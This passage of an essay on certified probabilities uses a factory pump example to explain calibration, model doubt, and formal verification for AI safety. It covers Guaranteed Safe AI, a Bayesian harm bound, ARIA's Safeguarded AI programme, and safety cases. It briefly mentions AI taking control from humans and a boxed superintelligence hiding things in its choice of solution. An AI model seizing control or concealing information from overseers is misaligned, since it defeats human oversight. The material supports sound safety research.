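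Scoring forecasts by the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that the pump will stop with probability 0.224 would expect a difference of 0.348 if they stated 0.224, but only 0.224 if they stated 0. The score used in the liver disease experiments had the same weakness.

### The choice of claims

Calibration is a property of a series of claims and gives little information about any one of them. For example, a month without a pump failure is only 1.16 times as probable if the chance of failure is 0.1 as it is if the chance is 0.224, so observing one such month gives almost no reason to prefer either figure.

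The result also depends on how we group the claims. Suppose 40 of the inspector's 80 pumps with probability 0.1 are old and 40 are new, and all 8 that stopped were old. The inspector is calibrated for the 80 pumps together, but 20% of the old ones stopped and none of the new ones did. The owner of an old pump should therefore not rely on the 0.1. Dividing the pumps further, by manufacturer or by room, could change the result again, but each group would have fewer cases to judge by.

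A forecaster who can choose the claims can also improve the score by adding easy ones. Suppose the overconfident inspector adds 900 obviously true claims about the pumps, each with probability 1. The Brier score falls from 0.132 to 0.013, although the forecasts about stops haven't changed. Scores are comparable only if the forecasters made claims about the same events, and a third party should choose those events before seeing any results.

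Claims may also share a cause. If the 100 pumps have one power supply, as in the earlier example, all of them stop in a month with a power cut, and about three stop in an average month without one. The probability of 0.224 is right for each pump, but the number that stop in a month is never close to 22. A month with 100 pumps counts as one case for testing the probability of a power cut.

### How many cases a test needs

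Testing small probabilities requires a long record of claims and outcomes. If 100 independent claims each have a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none comes true. If the probability is really 2%, that chance is still 13%. With 1,600 such claims, we would expect 16 to come true at 1% and 32 at 2%. If we choose 2% when at least 23 come true and 1% otherwise, we will be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever figure is right.

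The next table uses the same error rate and assumes the outcomes are independent. The last column shows how long it would take to collect the cases from one pump at one claim a month.

| Probabilities to tell apart | Cases needed, roughly | Years with one pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.224 and 0.3 | 360 | 30 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1,600 | 130 |
| 0.224 and 0.24 | 7,500 | 630 |
| 0.0001 and 0.0002 | 160,000 | 13,000 |

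The difference between 0.224 and 0.24 comes from the staff shortages that the five-line program left out. Anyone who knows the factory could notice this omission by reading the program, but detecting it from the pump's record would take centuries. Coherence tests don't require known outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar were also able to apply theirs to stock movements two, five and ten years ahead.

### A proof that a probability passed the test

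A certificate can include the comparison of stated probabilities with events. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, by D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, presents a logic called TPTND, in which a proof can conclude that a process is trustworthy. The logic is typed, here meaning that each line of a proof labels a process with one of its possible outputs. The line can give the output's assumed probability, or its expected or observed frequency in *n* runs.

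The test compares the assumed probability *a* with the observed frequency *f*. If they differ by no more than a threshold ε(*n*), the proof may conclude "Trust". If they differ by more, it may conclude "UTrust" (untrustworthy). The user chooses how the threshold depends on *n*, the number of runs. The examples use a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true probability in at least 95% of samples.

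In one example, a die shows a five in 5 of 10 throws. The interval around that frequency runs from 0.19 to 0.81 and doesn't contain 1/6, so the proof's conclusion is that the die is untrustworthy as a fair die. After 30 throws in total, the frequency is close enough to 1/6 that the conclusion changes to "Trust".

Other rules combine processes. If one die shows a one with probability 2/3 and another, independent die shows a two with probability 1/6, one can prove that both will happen in 1/9 of the throws. A user can also compare this figure with an observed frequency.

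D'Asaro and colleagues also imagine a company that sells software for shortlisting job applicants but keeps its code secret. A tester compares the share of women on the shortlist with their share of the Italian population, and the proof serves as a certificate. A shortlist with 2 women out of 10 passes the test, but one with 7 out of 30 fails despite having a larger share of women, because the smaller sample gives a wider interval and so rules out fewer values.

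"Trust" therefore means only that the data are consistent with the assumed probability. If the pump runs for ten months without stopping, the 95% interval for its monthly probability of stopping is 0 to 0.31. The claim of 0.224 passes, but so would claims of 0.001 and 0.3.

It also matters whether the hypothesis and the number of trials were fixed in advance. In another example, a coin lands heads once in 10 tosses, and the hypothesis that it is fair fails the test. The user then assumes that heads has probability 0.3, and this hypothesis passes on the same 10 tosses. Revising the hypothesis this way can be reasonable, but the data that suggested it are poor evidence for it. A producer could also keep throwing a die until the test gives the desired result.

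A checker can confirm the interval and each step of the proof, but it takes the number of throws and their results as premises. For the pump, a third party would also need to know that the owner fixed the probability and the length of the test in advance and recorded every stop.

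## What a third party may conclude from a certified probability

When a checker accepts the pump's certificate, a third party may conclude that the pump stops this month with probability 0.224 if the probabilities are 0.2 for a power cut, 0.1 for a worn seal and 0.3 for a missed alarm, the three events are independent, nothing else stops the pump, and "stops" means the same in the program as it does to the owner. The conclusion also depends on the trusted base. A certificate for an entailed interval supports a conclusion of the same form with fewer conditions.

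People can easily drop these conditions when they pass the number on. The computer checked only a statement about the program, but "A computer has checked that the probability is 0.224" sounds like a statement about the pump. Before applying the number to the pump, the third party has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

### Doubt about the model

Call the certified probability *p* and the chance that the model is wrong *m*. If the model is wrong, the probability of the event could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall probability is therefore at least *p*(1 − *m*) and at most *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*. With *m* = 0.05, this gives:

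| Certified probability | Lowest overall probability | Highest overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.263 |
| 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.051 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000095 | 0.050 |

Doubt about the model changes the pump's 0.224 only modestly, but it accounts for nearly all of the upper limit for a rare accident. Lowering a certified bound from one in a thousand to one in a million might take a producer years, yet it would reduce the upper limit only from 0.051 to 0.050. Certifying *p* to more decimals adds almost nothing until somebody reduces *m* or shows that the accident would be unlikely even if the model were wrong.

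*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) develops this argument for scientific reports on catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

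Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a report's reasoning raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, because almost any probability is higher than that. This holds even though a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. Doubt lowers an estimate that is very close to 1. Ord and colleagues add that even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

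*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics, though Mangano may well be right that the risk is negligible.

### Which doubts a certificate removes

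Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory and the model need only be adequate for the purpose, but the calculations have to be correct. The chance that the argument holds is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

A certificate improves the last factor, the probability that the calculations are correct, and errors are common enough to make this worthwhile. Ord and colleagues cite research that found dose errors in 1–2% of hospital drug administrations, and errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.99, the model is adequate with probability 0.95, and the calculations are correct with probability 0.97.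 The argument then fails with probability 0.088, and a perfect check of the calculations reduces this only to 0.06.

No such check would have helped with the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the theory well enough, but they predicted 4–8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin, by contrast, was working from an incomplete theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.

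A safety argument can also have a flaw that experts miss for years. One report on an American particle collider put the risk of a disaster from "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap after the collider had run for five years. The report relied on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions, but observers exist only where their planet has survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a tiny risk, below one in a trillion per year.

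A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the LHC for combining arguments in this way. Its first argument is that any black holes would decay at once. Its second is that stable black holes could not lose their electric charge. Its third is that, if both of those fail, the survival of dense stars shows that black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

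If two arguments each fail with probability 0.05 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0025. If they share a false assumption, the probability that both fail can be as high as 0.05. For example, if an engineer's notes left out a pump's motor, two language models that each wrote a program for the pump from those notes would both leave it out.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for the developers of safety-critical AI systems to supply conditional guarantees of this kind. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification *relative to the world model*. For an AI that controls the pump, the specification might be that the pump stops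 in a given month with probability at most 0.25.

They rank each part on a scale that starts at 0, for having no such part or, in the verifier's case, no quantitative guarantee. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Lower level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
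| Specification | 1: a group of people judges the system's safety | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier of at least level 8. At that level, the verifier searches for failures and can calculate how much it has not yet covered. The pump's certificate would reach level 9 or 10, and its model would reach level 3 if experts had audited the whole program. The scales are separate, so a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator would still give no information about how well the simulator matches the world.

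Engineers already use something similar, the fault tree, to show which combinations of failures cause an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues note that calculating with a fault tree amounts to deduction in probabilistic logic. In their example, two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/*n*. If the failures are independent, both components fail with probability at most 1/*n*², which is one in ten thousand for *n* = 100. Without independence, the upper bound is one in a hundred.

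### What if the world model is wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect critics to object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Their first reply is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. In their formal definition, the model gives a *set* of probability distributions for each state and action, and the verifier may return a range. This is especially useful for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model can allow many kinds of behaviour, and the guarantee must then hold for all of them.

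For the pump, we could drop the 0.3 and assume nothing about what the staff do. If power cuts and worn seals are still independent, the pump stops with probability between 0.2 and 0.28. The upper limit is higher than 0.224, but it no longer depends on how attentive the staff are. The range still doesn't account for causes missing from the model, such as a burnt-out motor.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With ε = 0.001 per day, that is 0.69 after a year. The guarantee is stronger over a shorter period, so they suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also want software to monitor for signs that the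 model is inaccurate and hand control to a simpler backup system if it finds any.

They also reply that the dangers that worry them most, such as an AI taking control from humans, would require the AI to carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it is predictable enough for a good world model. This reply is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while the guarantee has to cover every action it might take. The AI's own understanding of the world may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

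Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This seems right, but it is a stronger reason to write the assumptions down than to accept any particular value of *m*.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A third party may have several models and not know which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of them is right. The average of their predicted probabilities of harm could be far too low if the member who is right is in the minority, but the highest can't be lower than the correct one.

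Theories differ in plausibility, and a far-fetched one shouldn't be enough to rule out every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore multiply each theory's plausibility, given the data, by the probability of harm it predicts. They select the theory with the largest product and use its prediction as the bound. An AI could then reject any action whose bound is too high.

Here is how this could work for the pump, with invented plausibilities:

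| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of a stop | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three faults are independent | 0.6 | 0.224 | 0.134 |
| A worn seal drowns out the alarm | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| The motor is about to fail | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 0.37, but the bound is 0.9 because the motor theory has the largest product of plausibility and prediction. A theory with plausibility 0.001 under which the pump is certain to stop would have a product of only 0.001, so it wouldn't affect the bound.

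Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound is eventually correct if the observations are independent and come from the same process. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most plausible and stays so. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must predict at least as much harm, because it is no more plausible.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes. Suppose an inspection lowers the motor theory's plausibility to 0.05 and raises the independent theory's to 0.75. The independent theory now has the largest product, and the bound falls to 0.224. If worn seals do drown out the alarm, the correct figure is 0.28 and the bound is too low. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for observations that are not independent. They warn that their bounds hold only with some probability, which is generally lower for tighter bounds.

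The true theory must also be on the list with a plausibility above zero before any data arrive. If none of the theories mentions the motor, more data will favour whichever theory comes closest to the truth, and that theory may still predict too little harm. The method therefore chooses between models that somebody has thought of. A program also has to estimate the plausibilities, which may take a lot of computation.

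### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools to produce such guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper". Powerful AI would help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and would then search for proofs that an AI controller is safe in that model. A formally verified checker would check the proofs. Dalrymple wanted one framework to support many modelling languages, including ProbLog, and to represent uncertainty both with and without probabilities. Teams of people would audit the models, because the whole certification would depend on those models.

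ARIA planned to give £18 million of the programme's £59 million to one organisation for the machine learning, according to its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*. It stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not select none.

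Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), that the plan was replaced and the £18 million went to open-source tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. AI agents are the tools' main intended users. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, also pays for applications, starting with cybersecurity, and aims to move on to systems such as power grids and medical devices.

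The 2024 plan was also meant to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely consensus less likely and wants to use the tools to make society more resilient instead. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says a general slowdown is no longer realistic, partly because China is working to make its own advanced chips. Dalrymple now hopes that well-behaved AIs will use the tools to prove things to each other and cooperate against dangerous ones.

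The guarantees are still conditional after the changes. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit those carefully. Part of the money therefore funds tools that show readers hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann suggests that scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics or ecosystems, may need to be verified for consistency instead of correctness. A certificate of consistency would resemble the witness of coherence for a set of probabilities.

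### Can anyone write the premises?

Critics doubt that people can write good enough models. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

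Biology is perhaps the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example an AI that screens DNA sequences, with a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

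Defenders of formal methods accept many of these points but draw a different conclusion. They expect AI to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become more dangerous, so the limited use of formal methods so far may be a poor guide to their future. They have been right about AI and mathematics. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues could still say that proofs about even simple software required a great deal of expert labour, but AI can now write long formal proofs itself. However, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds worry mainly about missing knowledge, such as facts about RNA, which a better prover doesn't supply.

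Dalrymple's answer in the interview is to choose easier things to prove. It may not be possible to verify that a genetic sequence is harmless, but it might be possible to verify that an automated factory makes only face masks. Good scientific theories are also much simpler than good engineering designs, so scientists could audit a proof's premises even if the proof itself were far too long for anyone to follow. Dalrymple thinks this audit could require thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists.

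The result would be a proof that, "if science is true", the probability of some disaster is small. That assumption may be mild for a power grid, because physicists have tested their theories far beyond the conditions found there. It is a much stronger assumption for a model of how people will react to a new technology.

In Dalrymple's proposal, a boxed superintelligence would solve only problems with a provably unique best answer, so it could not hide anything in its choice of solution. Dalrymple guesses that such problems account for 5–12% of GDP. Even this rough, optimistic estimate leaves most of the economy outside the guarantee.

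### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in several industries ask for one, and AI developers have begun to write them. A program that could calculate how confident a reader should be in the whole argument would supply the missing value of *m*.

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that supporters of these techniques had usually offered an example in which the result looked plausible, and had seldom run controlled experiments or compared the results with historical cases. They showed that the techniques could also give implausible results, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

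Averaging, as Bonsai does, can hide a weak claim. If an argument depends on ten claims with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.1, the average is 0.91, but the probability that all the claims are true is at most 0.1.

Probabilistic logic avoids this mistake, since it never gives a conjunction a higher probability than its least likely part. A reader can also use the theorem of Suppes and Adams to get an upper limit on *m* by adding up the doubts about the separate premises. If the doubt is 0.01 about the meaning of "stops", 0.02 about independence and 0.03 about the list of causes, *m* is at most 0.06, provided these figures are right. But somebody still has to estimate them, and no certificate can show that the estimates are good. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take another argument at a higher level.

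In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such confidence for an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to do serious harm in cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. They proposed a panel of language models to judge the individual claims, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce and the process more transparent. However, models with similar training could make the same mistake.

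A third party often needs to know only whether *m* is high enough to change the decision. With the earlier threshold of 0.15 for repairing the pump, the certified probability of 0.224 justifies the repair unless *m* is more than about 0.33. An owner can probably judge whether more than about a third of such models are badly wrong without an exact figure.

Suppose a regulator allows a machine only if the probability of an accident is at most 0.01, and the developer has certified 0.001. In the worst case, the certificate is enough only if *m*, the probability that the model is inadequate, is below about 0.009. The developer must then either defend the claim that the model is more than 99% certain to be adequate or show that an accident would be unlikely even if the model failed.

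### When people dispute the premises

A certificate remains useful to people who reject some of its premises, because they can see what they disagree about. For the pump, the list is short:

| Premise | What could help to settle it | Effect of one alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A power cut has probability 0.2 | The electricity company's records | 0.12 gives 0.146 |
| A worn seal has probability 0.1 | Inspection reports | 0.05 gives 0.212 |
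| A missed alarm has probability 0.3 | Staff rotas and test alarms | 0.4 gives 0.232 |
| The faults are independent | Records of faults in the same month | Any dependence gives 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Nothing else stops the pump | Engineers and repair records | Motor failures in 5% of months give 0.263 |
| "Stops" has the owner's meaning | The owner, or a contract | Depends on the definition |

Suppose the owner puts the seal's probability at 0.05 and an insurer puts it at 0.15. Both should favour the repair at either value, so they can leave the question open. If they disagree about whether a power cut has probability 0.12 or 0.2, the decision depends on which is right, and they need the electricity company's records. They don't have to argue about the calculation in either case.

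Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind their risk figures and regulators can reject them. A regulator would also have to confirm that the certificate belongs to the system under review. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a valid proof about last year's version of a controller may not apply to the version running now.

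The premise that nothing else stops the pump is harder to settle than the others, because no set of records can establish it. But if the pump stops even once in a month when the power stayed on and the seal was sound, the program is missing a cause, and everyone who relied on the probability of 0.224 knows that this premise was false.
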